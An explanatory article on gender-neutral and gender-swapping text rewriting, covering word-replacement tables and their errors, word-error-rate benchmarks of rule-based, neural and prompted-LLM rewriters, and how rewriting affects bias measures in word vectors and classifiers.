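A program that replaces strings of letters instead of whole words will make absurd mistakes. Draelos reports that replacing "man" with "woman" turned "manor" into "womanor". Replacing it with "person" would turn "German" into "Gerperson" and "manager" into "personager". Matching whole words prevents these mistakes unless "German" is on the list of words to replace. An automatic search for words ending in "-man" would add it, which is why Bartl and Leavy had to check so much by hand.

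Whole words can still have two meanings. Draelos's program changes "Count" to "Countess" and "Miss" to "Mister" only when they are capitalized, so that "I count the apples" doesn't become "I countess the apples". But the first word of a sentence is also capitalized, so "Count the apples" would still become "Countess the apples". A part-of-speech tagger that distinguishes the verb from the title would be more reliable.

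Some published lists contain words that do not belong in them. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni et al., 2025) reviewed the word lists that researchers use to measure and reduce bias. It found that many were short, that some counted "nurse" as a female word, and that some included animals, such as "cow" and "bull". A developer who used a list that includes "nurse" for rewriting would replace a word that is already neutral.

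A program can replace names by mistake when they match a table entry. Vanmassenhove and colleagues have entries for "foreman" and "postman", so a program that applied these without checking for names would turn the boxer George Foreman into George Supervisor and the critic Neil Postman into Neil Mail Carrier. Bartl and Leavy left a word alone if it was part of a named entity, meaning the name of a particular person, organisation, work or place. This should also protect *Death of a Salesman* and the Dallas Cowboys. Software for finding names makes mistakes, however, so some names will still be replaced.

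Draelos has a person check the names instead. The program lists every proper noun with example sentences, and the editor decides which ones are characters. This is manageable for a novel, even one like *The Great Gatsby* with more than 80 named characters, but not for the training data of a language model. After reading the whole of the swapped *Gatsby*, Draelos edited about 38 of its 3,407 sentences by hand. For *Pride and Prejudice*, the final review covered only excerpts, and Draelos edited about 15 of 7,104 sentences. Some of these edits were matters of taste, but the difference suggests that Draelos found fewer mistakes in the second book because the review covered less of it.

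### One replacement for every meaning

Many gendered words have several good replacements, and published lists often differ in which they use. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024), a study of how language models handle reforms to gendered language, has 52 sets of neutral, feminine and masculine nouns. Its choices differ from those in the rewriters' tables even for common words.

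| Gendered word | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| chairman | chair (Sun and colleagues) | chairperson (Bartl and Leavy) |
| mankind | humanity (Sun and colleagues) | humankind (Vanmassenhove and colleagues) |
| weatherman | weather reporter (Sun and colleagues) | meteorologist (*Do language models practice what they preach?*) |
| congresswoman | member of congress (Vanmassenhove and colleagues) | congressperson (Bartl and Leavy) |
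| forewoman | supervisor (Vanmassenhove and colleagues) | foreperson (Bartl and Leavy) |

Some of these differences are only a matter of style, but others change the meaning. A weatherman who reads out the forecast may have no training in meteorology, so "meteorologist" may be inaccurate. "Supervisor" is a natural word for the foreman of a building site, but the foreman of a jury does not supervise the other jurors. "Foreperson" fits both, though it is less familiar.

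The trouble is worse when a word has an unrelated second meaning. Vanmassenhove and colleagues change "freshman" to "first-year student", which would turn a freshman senator into a "first-year student senator". They also change "steward" to "flight attendant", so a union's shop steward would become a "shop flight attendant". The catalogue sample that Bartl and Leavy print replaces "bondsman" with "slave", which is correct for an old sense of the word, but in American news a bondsman is usually someone who puts up bail money. The sample also replaces "callboy" with "sex worker", although in a theatre a callboy tells actors when to go on stage.

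Even a near-synonym can change the tone or meaning. A hitman kills for money, while "assassin" suggests a prominent victim and often a political motive. The table by Vanmassenhove and colleagues replaces "workmanlike" with "skillful", but calling a performance workmanlike is faint praise. Bartl and Leavy replace "womanism" with "feminism", although womanism is a movement centred on Black women, and its name distinguishes it from feminism.

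Some replacements are not neutral. In Bartl and Leavy's sample, "womanly" and "girlish" become "feminine", and the adjective "man-hating" becomes "misandry", a noun meaning hatred of men. "Boyish" does get a neutral replacement, "childish". These words describe gender, so removing the affix does not remove the gender, and the catalogue would probably have been better without them.

Developers can fix some of these problems with longer entries, such as one for "shop steward". They can also give the table to a language model, but the choice of replacements still matters. The prompt in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* pairs "bride" and "groom" with "betrothed", which means engaged, and "uncle" and "aunt" with "relative", which could also mean a cousin.

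Bartl and Leavy acknowledge that replacing words without looking at the context may have produced nonsense. They describe this as a trade-off between text quality and automation. The trade-off may be reasonable for training data, because most of the worst examples involve rare words. It is much less reasonable for a document people will read, where a single error like "shop flight attendant" for "shop steward" would make the reader doubt the rest.

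### "A" and "an"

A new noun may need a different article. If the program changes only the noun, "a hitman" becomes "a assassin" and "a horsewoman" becomes "a equestrian". Bartl and Leavy also replace "artilleryman" with "cannoneer", which turns "an artilleryman" into "an cannoneer".

A wrong "a" or "an" is easy to repair. After each replacement, the program can check whether the word before it is "a" or "an" and, if so, choose between them by the first sound of the new word. It can't go by spelling, because "human-made" takes "a" while "honest" takes "an". If an adjective separates the article from the noun, as in "a ruthless assassin", the article doesn't need to change. Ayon and Adrita warn that their package leaves the surrounding grammar alone, and they call it a drafting aid.

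### Is "actor" neutral?

Replacing "chairman" and "chairwoman" with "chairperson" removes both gendered words, but replacing "actress" with "actor" removes the women's word and keeps the men's. If "actor" still suggests a man, the result is a masculine default rather than a neutral term.

Papers have handled words like "actor" differently. *How far can bias go?* (2024), which traces bias from training data into finished models, notes that in pairs like "prince" and "princess" the form without an ending is usually the masculine one. It replaces masculine titles such as "spokesman" in its list of occupations but keeps "actor". *MisgenderMender* (2024), a study of ways to correct misgendering, has a table of feminine, masculine and neutral words. It took the neutral words from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, then deleted every row in which the neutral word was the same as the masculine one.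 A row for "actress" and "actor" could therefore survive only if GPT-4 suggested a different neutral word, such as "performer". As a result, no masculine form counts as neutral in the table, though this may simply be because the study needed three different words in each row.

Neither rule suits every word. "Poet" and "author" no longer suggest a man, largely because hardly anyone writes "poetess" or "authoress" now. "Waiter" still does for many people, since "waitress" remains common, and "server" avoids the problem where readers know the word. "Actor" is somewhere in between. Draelos similarly judged that a modern reader would find a woman called "mayoress" stranger than a woman called "mayor", so the program changes "mayoress" to "mayor" but never the reverse.

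Even if "actor" still has masculine associations, using it for women too may weaken them over time, just as using "chairperson" for both men and women is meant to.

Replacing feminine words with masculine ones also causes errors when a text uses both. "Actors and actresses" becomes "actors and actors", and an award for best actress becomes a second award for best actor. A table entry for the whole phrase would fix the first error. The program should leave "actress" alone in the award's name, since the two awards differ by gender.

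### Mistakes in the published tables

The printed tables contain plain errors as well as debatable choices. Sun and colleagues pair "policewoman" with "police officers", so a program that followed the table would change "a policewoman" to "a police officers". They list "policewomen" but not "policemen", and "fireman" but not "firemen".

In the tables by Vanmassenhove and colleagues, "cleaning lady" becomes "cleaners" and "cleaning men" becomes "cleaner". The replacements alternate between singular and plural, as they do for the other job titles, but the two middle terms are in the wrong order. The plurals "boss ladies" and "executrixes" become the singulars "boss" and "executor". "Heroine" appears twice, first with "hero" and then with "heroes", but the second entry should be for "heroines". In many programming languages, a second entry for the same word overwrites the first, so a program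 using this table could replace "heroine" with "heroes".

Bartl and Leavy's sample misspells "craftsperson" as "craftsoerson". It also replaces "churchmanship", a word for someone's style of Anglican worship, with "chairpersonship". This looks like a copying mistake, because "chairpersonship" is the replacement for "chairmanship", the entry just above.

A misspelling does more damage in the second column than in the first. In the first column, Vanmassenhove and colleagues print "workmanline" for "workmanlike", so a program would leave "workmanlike" unchanged. The misspelling "craftsoerson" is in the second column, so it would appear in the rewritten text wherever the original had "craftswoman".

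A mistake in an appendix may not be in the program, though. Vanmassenhove and colleagues' appendix lists "waiter" as the replacement for "waitress", but Bartl and Leavy, who used the list in their own work, give it as "server". The printed table and the working list evidently differ in at least this entry.

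## Benchmark tests of rewriting accuracy

Benchmarks measure how often a rewriter fails. They compare its output with references, which are neutral versions of the same sentences, written or checked by people.

### Word error rate

The usual measure is word error rate (WER), which counts the corrections an output would need. Let S be the number of wrong words to replace, D the number of surplus words to delete, I the number of missing words to insert, and N the number of words in the reference. Then

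WER = (S + D + I) / N.

For the earlier example, "She runs her bakery alone and says it suits her", the reference is "They run their bakery alone and say it suits them", which has ten words. If a program gets everything right except "says", its output needs one correction, so the WER is 1/10, or 10%. The original sentence differs from the reference in five words, so a program that changed nothing would score 50%. For a whole benchmark, researchers add up the corrections in all the sentences and divide by the total number of words in the references.

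WER ignores how serious a mistake is. In one headline that Sun and colleagues tested, a football manager's failure "could cost him his job". Their neural rewriter got both pronouns right but dropped a space, producing "could cost them theirjob". Fixing this takes two corrections in a 14-word headline, replacing "theirjob" with "their" and inserting "job". The original headline also needs two corrections, for "him" and "his", so leaving it unchanged would give the same WER as the rewrite with the missing space.

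### The 2021 results

Sun and colleagues tested their programs on 500 sentence pairs, 100 each from Twitter, Reddit, news articles, film quotes and jokes. Half the sentences from each source were feminine and half masculine. Vanmassenhove and colleagues used three test sets, for which a linguist wrote the neutral versions. One, WinoBias+, consists of artificial sentences about people in various jobs, such as "The laborer handed the application to the editor because she wanted the job." The other two contain real sentences, one from film and television subtitles (OpenSubtitles) and the other from Reddit.

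| Test set | Sentences | WER with no change | Rule-based rewriter | Neural rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 500 | 12.40% | 0.63% | 0.99% |
| WinoBias+ | 3,167 | 8.76% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| OpenSubtitles | 500 | 14.09% | 0.45% | 0.18% |
| Reddit | 500 | 11.02% | 0.52% | 0.02% |

Both teams ran the rule-based program on a large collection of gendered sentences, then trained a small translation-style neural model to turn each original into the program's output. Sun and colleagues used their 15 million Wikipedia sentences, and Vanmassenhove and colleagues used about 2.3 million sentences from Reddit. Sun and colleagues also added sentences that needed no change, which made up 30% of the training set, so that the model would learn when to leave text alone. Once trained, such a model needs no parser or grammar checker. Training Vanmassenhove and colleagues' model took 6.2 hours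 and 2.64 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

The difficulty with "her" made the rules by Sun and colleagues less accurate on feminine sentences. Their neural model was also less accurate on these, but because it was trained on fewer of them. About 70% of the gendered sentences from Wikipedia were masculine. Sun and colleagues had added gender-swapped copies to even out the numbers, but they thought more feminine sentences from real text would probably help. A benchmark drawn at random from Wikipedia would have partly hidden this weakness.

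### How a model can do better than the rules it learned from

Vanmassenhove and colleagues went through the output by hand and sorted the mistakes. The table below merges some of their smaller categories.

| Type of mistake | Rules, WinoBias+ | Rules, OpenSubtitles | Rules, Reddit | Neural, all three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | 9 | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| Wrong form of "they" | 12 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
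| Correction unrelated to gender | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| "'s" taken for "is" instead of "has" | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Spacing | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Other | 0 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 21 | 24 | 43 | 14 |

The corrections unrelated to gender came from LanguageTool, the grammar checker, which changed "Bit pricey" to "A bit pricey" and "cause" to "because". Informal writing also caused tagging errors. In "looked at her weird", the tagger labeled "her" as a possessive, so the program wrote "looked at their weird".

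The neural model learned from output that contained all these kinds of mistake, yet it made far fewer of them, probably because the mistakes were scattered. A tagger may mislabel "her" in a few sentences, but it labels the word correctly in thousands of similar ones. Training pushes a model towards the most common answer for each kind of sentence, which here was the correct one. If the rules had made the same mistake every time, the model would have copied it.

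The model also received the original sentence, with its singular subject intact, while LanguageTool did not. This would help explain why the model corrected many verbs that were far from their pronouns.

The neural model by Sun and colleagues had a higher error rate than the rules it learned from. Vanmassenhove and colleagues suggest that their model did better because their rules supplied cleaner training examples. The choice of text probably mattered too. Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained their model on Reddit text, and it did best on natural text from Reddit, whereas Sun and colleagues trained on tidy Wikipedia sentences and tested partly on Twitter and Reddit. Nearly half of their model's mistakes involved spaces, emojis and symbols such as "@", but it made fewer mistakes than the rules on pronouns and verbs.

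*Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text* reversed the process to keep the rules' mistakes out of the model's answers. The researchers collected web text that already contained neutral words, used the tables backwards to make gendered versions, and trained a model to recover the original text. Any mistakes by the rules were therefore in the input, and the answer was always something a person had written. This model scored 0.40% on Reddit, against 0.46% for one they trained in the usual direction. The difference was similarly small on the other test sets, so the direction hardly matters for English. Neither model changed any of the 500 test sentences that had no gendered words.

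### What an error rate below 1% means

An error rate of 0.63% sounds almost perfect, but most words in a gendered sentence need no change. A program that did nothing would still score only 12.40% on the benchmark by Sun and colleagues. It is more informative to divide the remaining error by the error from doing nothing:

0.63 / 12.40 ≈ 5%.

The rules by Vanmassenhove and colleagues also leave about 5% on Reddit (0.52 / 11.02) and about 3% on OpenSubtitles. Sun and colleagues' neural model leaves 8%.

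This ratio includes damage to words that were fine before, as when LanguageTool added "A" to "Bit pricey", so it does not mean that the program missed one gendered word in twenty. It also depends on how many easy words the benchmark contains. "He" always becomes "they", so a test set full of "he" will produce a low ratio even if the program handles "her" badly.

Proofreaders will care more about how many sentences contain a mistake. In 2024, Rarrick and colleagues ran the rules by Sun and colleagues on a new set of English sentences in which only pronouns marked gender. WER was between 0.53% and 0.65%, much as in 2021, which is good evidence that the original result was sound. But between 3.8% and 5.6% of the sentences, or roughly one in twenty, did not match the reference exactly.

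Sun and colleagues' neural rewriter was not available, and Rarrick and colleagues could not reproduce the published results of the one by Vanmassenhove and colleagues.

Very small error rates also depend heavily on the references. *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text* rescored the output of Vanmassenhove and colleagues' model after removing some grammatical corrections unrelated to gender from the test references. On Reddit, the model's WER rose from 0.02% to 0.75%. The researchers had expected some increase, because the model also made such corrections and these now counted as mistakes. Given a change of that size, a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point is a poor reason to prefer one rewriter to another.

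Reference rewrites vary even between careful people. In *A Rewriting Approach for Gender Inclusivity in Portuguese* (Veloso, Coheur and Ribeiro, 2023), several researchers neutralised the same 100 Portuguese sentences. Their versions differed by a word error rate (WER) of 2.15% and matched exactly on 82% of the sentences. Portuguese marks gender on far more words than English and has no settled neutral forms, so people neutralising English would probably agree more often, though they could still disagree about "themself" and "themselves", or "chair" and "chairperson".

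A rewrite can also get a perfect score and still be unclear. Bartl and Leavy give the example of Zachary, a fireman who is opposed to commitments because "his parents' relationship was marked by conflict". The neutral version reads "since their parents' relationship was marked by conflict, they are opposed to commitments". Every replacement is correct, but the parents now seem to oppose commitments. If the reference contained the same words, the WER would be zero.

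### Did the tests cover job titles?

These benchmarks barely test the noun tables. Sun and colleagues tested a program that included their list of 11 nouns, but they chose the test sentences by pronoun and do not mention nouns in their account of the mistakes. Vanmassenhove and colleagues made noun replacement optional. They also chose sentences by pronoun, and none of their error categories covers a wrong or missing noun, so they seem to have either switched the option off or had almost no nouns to replace. The benchmark figures would therefore be the same whether mistakes such as "shop flight attendant" were common or rare.

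The best available evidence on nouns comes from a test of a language model, not a lookup table. Rarrick and colleagues asked GPT-4 to neutralise English translations from four languages. When only pronouns marked gender and everyone in the sentence had the same gender, GPT-4 matched the reference 98% to 99% of the time. When the sentence or its source also contained a gendered noun, the match rate fell to between 53% and 76%. These sentences were harder because GPT-4 had to consult the source to see which nouns should stay gendered. The scoring was also strict, so "Chairperson" counted as wrong for "Mr. President" because the reference had "Honored President".

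But many of the mistakes were real. A Turkish-speaking annotator examined 381 failed neutral rewrites of such sentences, and missed nouns accounted for about half of the errors. Nouns were evidently much harder than pronouns for GPT-4, and a lookup table that can't use context has no obvious advantage over it.

### Noisy text

The neural rewriter by Vanmassenhove and colleagues had scored higher than the rule-based version on all three test sets, but it failed when Bartl and Leavy used it on their collection of about 250 million tokens of web pages, news and Wikipedia. It often turned email addresses, digits and rare words into unintelligible text, so Bartl and Leavy went back to the rule-based version. They give no error rate for the neural rewriter.

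The two kinds of program fail differently because they produce text differently. A table copies every word that it doesn't list, so an email address comes out unchanged. A neural rewriter generates the whole sentence again and can damage any part that should stay the same. There was an early hint of this in 2021, when Vanmassenhove and colleagues found six mistakes in the neural output for Reddit. Four were deleted spaces, and two involved emojis or other characters that were not in the model's training data. A test set of 500 sentences contains far fewer such oddities than a large collection of web text.

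### Asking a language model to do it

The 2021 neural rewriters were small models that could do only this task. A developer today would more likely instruct a general language model to do it. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares medical triage advice from language models with doctors' judgement, includes a prompt with a small replacement table and an instruction to keep all other medical content exactly as written. The prompt changes "66-year-old male" to "66-year-old patient" and "28F", an abbreviation for a 28-year-old woman, to "28". It also allows either "patient" or "person" for "man", a choice that a simple table could not make.

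No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a lookup table with a current language model on the same English sentences. The nearest comparison is from 2024, when Rarrick and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo against the rules by Sun and colleagues. They gave the model a short instruction, either alone or with five examples. The sentences were English translations from four languages, and only their pronouns marked gender. Each cell shows the share of sentences that matched the reference exactly, followed by the word error rate (WER).

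| Translated from | Rules | GPT-3.5, no examples | GPT-3.5, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 96.2% / 0.53% | 97.2% / 0.80% | 98.9% / 0.44% |
| Hungarian | 96.1% / 0.53% | 96.6% / 1.27% | 97.0% / 1.20% |
| Finnish | 95.2% / 0.62% | 94.8% / 1.75% | 96.8% / 1.54% |
| Persian | 94.4% / 0.65% | 95.6% / 1.11% | 97.8% / 1.01% |

GPT-3.5 got more sentences completely right than the rules did in seven of the eight comparisons, but it also had the higher word error rate (WER) in seven of the eight, because its mistakes were larger. The rules typically got one word wrong, whereas GPT-3.5 sometimes replaced the whole sentence with "none", apparently meaning that no change was needed. It did this with "He has no capacity to be a teacher", which gives a WER of 100% for that sentence, compared with 25% if it had left the sentence unchanged.

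Without examples, GPT-3.5 made 169 errors across the four languages. Only 49 involved a wrong pronoun or verb form. Another 41 were "none" answers, and 73 were changes unrelated to gender. Many of these changes were harmless, such as "gotten" for "got", but others altered the meaning. In one case, the model dropped "I believe that" from a sentence saying that somebody had been very successful, which turned an opinion into a statement of fact. An editor would find this kind of mistake hard to notice because the new sentence reads well.

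GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. The most relevant recent figure comes from *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, which required neutral versions of about 2,800 short English sentences. The paper tested several prompts with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 100 hand-labelled sentences. The best prompt produced correct rewrites 96% of the time. Most of its mistakes were minor cases of neutralising too much, not missed gendered words.

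This is encouraging but weak evidence. With 100 sentences, a score of 96% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 90% to 99%. The researchers also picked the best prompt using the same sentences, which tends to make the score higher than it would be on new ones. Smaller models did worse. Two annotators judged that models with seven or eight billion parameters had produced the requested gender in 85% and 87% of 200 rewrites, though these included masculine and feminine targets as well as neutral ones. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable and would probably do better, but nobody has measured how much better.

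*ProText* (2026) tests whether models misgender people during rewriting tasks other than gender-neutral rewriting, and *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) covers Polish rather than English. The Polish test scores how closely the whole passage matches the reference, so needless paraphrases and insertions lower the score. English tests could include the same check.

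### Combining the two

A lookup table takes almost no time or money to run. The rule-based part of Draelos's program processes a novel in under five minutes. The program also uses a language model for ambiguous pronouns, which takes a few hours because the provider limits the rate of requests. Rarrick and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 because GPT-4 was expensive. These differences hardly matter for a single document, but they do for a collection of billions of words.

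The stronger argument for tables is that they give control over which words change. Draelos swaps genders instead of neutralising them, but both tasks require a prompted model to change only the gendered words. In July 2026, Draelos gave ChatGPT the opening of *The Great Gatsby* and told it to swap only those words. ChatGPT changed the sex of the narrator's dog but left "a Finnish woman", who cooks his breakfast, unchanged. Draelos attributes this to gender bias in the model. That may be right, though one sentence is not enough to distinguish bias from an ordinary error.

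Draelos reports that the program makes no unwanted edits, because it can alter only words in its table and names that an editor has listed. This guarantee is limited because it treats every listed word as gendered, so changing "Count the apples" to "Countess the apples" would not count as an unwanted edit. The program also misses some words it should change. Draelos estimates the share of faulty sentences at 1.0% for *Gatsby*, but this figure comes from dividing 42 corrected sentences by the number of gendered words in the book. Dividing by the number of sentences gives 1.2%.

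For "her" and "his", which need context, the program uses a language model without letting it edit the text. It works like this:

1. A rule replaces each "her" with the placeholder "him/his", and each "his" with "her/hers".
2. The language model reads the sentence and returns only a list of the correct pronouns.
3. Another rule puts these pronouns into the sentence.
4. A final check confirms that each one is among the permitted choices, and logs any that is not for a person to review.

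The same method would work for neutralising, with "them/their" as the placeholder for "her". It could also handle nouns if the model chose between "supervisor" and "foreperson" for "foreman". *GeNRe* (2025) tried a looser combination for French, giving Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus a hand-made dictionary of collective nouns, and found the results promising.

Restricting the model in this way prevents it from dropping "I believe that" or answering "none", but it can still choose the wrong one of two permitted words. Reading *Gatsby*, Draelos found that "Daisy put her arm through his" had become "David put his arm through her", which passed the automatic check because "her" was on the list.

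## Word vectors and classifiers trained on rewritten text

Accurately rewritten text is useful as training data only if models learn fewer stereotypes from it. Word vectors are a good way to test this because training them takes little compute. Researchers can train one set from scratch on the original text and another on the rewritten text, then compare the two.

### Word vectors and the association test

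A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that represents a word. Word2Vec, a program that Google researchers released in 2013, learns these numbers from text. One version, continuous bag of words (CBOW), does this by predicting each word from the words around it. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors, so "doctor" ends up close to "physician". If "nurse" often appears near "she", its vector will also be closer to those of feminine words.

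The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses these similarities to measure stereotypes. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) describes it as an adaptation of the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people respond to words. WEAT compares two sets of target words, such as science and arts words, with two sets of attribute words, such as masculine and feminine words. For each target word, it subtracts the average similarity to the feminine words from the average similarity to the masculine ones. Here is an example with invented numbers and only one attribute word on each side:

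| Target word | Similarity to "man" | Similarity to "woman" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| physics | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| chemistry | 0.26 | 0.20 | +0.06 |
| poetry | 0.18 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| dance | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |

The raw WEAT statistic is the sum of the differences for the science words minus the sum for the arts words:

(0.10 + 0.06) − (−0.06 − 0.10) = 0.32.

A score of zero would mean no gap. Researchers also report an effect size, which *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) defines as the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of all the differences. Here the averages are 0.08 and −0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.095, so the effect size is 0.16 / 0.095 ≈ 1.68. The effect size cannot exceed 2 when the target sets are the same size.

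The two scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose a new model gives both science words a difference of +0.05 and both arts words −0.05. The raw statistic falls to 0.20, but the effect size rises to 1.73. The effect size rises, despite the narrower gap between the sets, because the words within each set now all have the same difference.

### Two models trained from scratch

Bartl and Leavy trained one Word2Vec model on their original collection of about 250 million tokens and another on a rewritten copy. Both models used CBOW with the standard settings. They rewrote the copy with rules by Vanmassenhove and colleagues, which replaced both pronouns and nouns.

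They made a third model by applying "hard debiasing" to the first. This method edits finished vectors rather than the training text. It uses pairs such as "he" and "she" to find the direction that corresponds to gender, then sets every neutral word's component in that direction to zero. It also makes neutral words equally distant from both members of each gendered pair, so that "babysit" is as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother".

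The standard WEAT lists include pronouns that the rewriter had removed from the text. Bartl and Leavy therefore used words it had left in place, such as "brother", "father" and "man", and their feminine counterparts. The table shows the five gender tests.

| Test | Raw statistic: original | Rewritten | Hard debiased | Effect size: original | Rewritten | Hard debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
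| Career / family | 1.28 | 1.06 | 0 | 1.95 | 1.92 | 1.69 |
| Maths / arts | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0 | 1.37 | 1.51 | 1.42 |
| Science / arts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.86 | 1.04 | 1.18 |
| Male- / female-dominated professions | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 0.42 |
| Computing / childcare | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.87 | 1.18 | 0.97 |

The paper labels the raw columns "Cohen's d", which normally means an effect size. But one test in those columns has a score of 2.97, which is impossible for a WEAT effect size, so the columns evidently contain the raw statistic.

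Bartl and Leavy conclude that rewriting reduced stereotyping, because the raw statistic fell on all five tests, with falls ranging from 5% for science and arts to 22% for professions. Hard debiasing did much better on this measure, scoring about zero on four tests.

Rewriting did little harm to the vectors' general quality. Bartl and Leavy correlated the vectors' similarities with the similarity scores in two standard lists of word pairs, SimLex-999 and WordSim-353. No correlation fell by more than 0.01, and one rose by 0.01.

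### How strong is the evidence of reduced bias?

The effect sizes are much less favourable. They rose on the maths and science tests, hardly changed for careers and professions, and fell sharply only on the computing and childcare test.

The raw statistic is a better guide than the effect size to whether the gap has narrowed, because dividing a tiny gap by a tiny standard deviation can give a large effect size. The hard-debiased model, for example, still has an effect size of 1.42 on the maths test although its raw gap is practically zero. A large effect size therefore does not mean that rewriting made the maths and science stereotypes worse.

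But the raw statistic can also change for reasons unrelated to gender. Bartl and Leavy also ran tests that didn't involve gender. On one, which measured whether flowers are closer than insects to pleasant words, the score fell from 1.95 to 1.82, or 7%. The score fell by 5% on a similar test comparing musical instruments with weapons, and rose by 9% on one about disease and health. The 5% fall for science and arts is no larger than these changes, and the 12% fall for maths and arts is only slightly larger. The falls of 15% to 22% on the other three gender tests are more convincing.

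The paper also reports only one model for each version of the text. Word2Vec starts from random numbers, so training it twice on the same text gives somewhat different vectors. Brunet and colleagues measured this variation with GloVe, another program for making word vectors. Their effect size for science and arts had a standard deviation between runs of 0.12 on New York Times articles and 0.15 on Simple English Wikipedia. If Word2Vec varies by a similar amount, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.2. Chance could then easily explain the rises of 0.14 and 0.18 on the maths and science tests, but is unlikely to explain the fall of 0.69 on computing and childcare.

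In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained 32 models for each combination of text and method. They found that most words' bias scores were reasonably consistent despite random variation between runs, but different formulas for measuring bias often gave conflicting results for the same vectors.

Bartl and Leavy's results show this kind of disagreement. They also used the Embedding Coherence Test, which ranks a list of words by closeness to masculine words and again by closeness to feminine words, then correlates the two rankings. A higher score means less bias. After rewriting, the score for professions improved from 0.47 to 0.56, but the score for computing and childcare fell from 0.17 to 0.09, even though WEAT effect size improved most on that test. The score for arts and science fell from 0.51 to 0.50, although the paper's text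 calls this an increase.

The reduction for professions is the best supported because it appears in both the raw WEAT statistic and the coherence test. It is still unclear which replacements caused it. The list of male-dominated professions includes "firefighter", "supervisor" and "officer", which the rewriter substitutes for gendered titles. Training models with only the pronouns or only the nouns replaced would separate the effects of the two kinds of replacement, and repeating each run several times would show how much of the reduction is due to chance.

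### The gender information that remains

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that after hard debiasing a word can stop being close to "woman" and still be close to other words with feminine associations. "Nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly feminine words than to masculine ones, but it stays near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Hard debiasing changes each word's position relative to the gender direction but leaves most distances between neutral words unchanged.

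One test used the 500 most masculine and 500 most feminine words in the original vectors, excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. A program sorted these words into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched gender 99.9% of the time before debiasing and 92.5% afterwards. In another test, a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, was trained on 1,000 words and then predicted the original gender association of 4,000 others. Debiasing lowered its accuracy only from 98% to 89%.

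Bartl and Leavy ran similar tests on their three models.

| Test | Original | Rewritten | Hard debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping by similarity | 66% | 64% | 93% |
| Trained classifier | 98% | 96% | 100% |

Bartl and Leavy take these results as a sign that rewriting has a more comprehensive effect than hard debiasing. Rewriting did better mainly because hard debiasing made the words easier to separate. Gonen and Goldberg had found that hard debiasing made words slightly harder to separate, and Bartl and Leavy do not explain the difference. Rewriting improved the scores by only two percentage points, and a classifier that is right 96% of the time has nearly all the gender information it needs. This is unsurprising, because the rewritten text still contained first names, family terms and the words "man" and "woman".

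No one appears to have repeated the experiment with the same rewriter. The closest later study is *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, by Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024). They merged each gendered pair, such as "he" and "she", into a single word throughout the text and trained Word2Vec from scratch. They then sorted 91 stereotyped professions into two groups by similarity. Averaged over 15 runs, the groups matched the stereotypes 58.0% of the time with the original text and 59.7% with the merged words. Merging did not help, though the original score was already so close to 50% that there was little bias to remove.

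Yarrabelly and colleagues suspected that the stereotypes came from first names. Replacing names with a placeholder made no difference by itself (the score was 58.4%), but the score fell to 51.6% when they also trained the model to tell masculine, feminine and neutral words apart. Names probably do matter, since feminine names stayed close to "nanny" and "hairdresser" even when other feminine words had moved away.

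### No vectors for "he" and "she"

Word2Vec can only make vectors for words in its training text. Once the rewriter has replaced every "he" and "she" with "they", the model has no vector for either pronoun. An application that later processes "She applied for the job" will have to skip "she" or treat it as an unknown word. That may be acceptable in a program that sorts articles by topic, but it would be a serious defect in one that must work out which character in a story "she" refers to.

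Bartl and Leavy accepted this loss because they were testing an idea and their bias measures did not need the pronouns. For future work, they suggest rewriting only a percentage of the pronouns, or only those used generically.

Rewriting only some of the pronouns would preserve the vectors for "he" and "she", but perhaps also the stereotypes in them. If a program replaced a random 80% of the pronouns, the remaining uses of "he" would still appear in the same kinds of sentence. "He" could therefore stay closer than "she" to "engineer", although "engineer" would appear more often with "they".

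Rewriting only generic uses would avoid changing the pronouns of real people. The program would have to distinguish "a doctor should know his patients" from a sentence about a particular doctor, which a lookup table can't do because it doesn't analyze context. This approach would also change much less text, since most pronouns in news articles and biographies refer to particular people.

Gender swapping avoids the problem because both pronouns stay in the text. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that swapping pronouns in documents about stereotyped professions reduced gender bias in language models of two sizes.

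### Predicting occupations from biographies

Word vectors are usually part of a larger system, so a lower WEAT score does not show that the system treats anyone more fairly. Studies of classifiers come closer to showing this because they measure mistakes about people.

For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They hid each biography's opening sentence, which named the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They then trained classifiers again after deleting the person's first name and 11 words: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms". Deleting these words removes much the same information as rewriting them, though more crudely.

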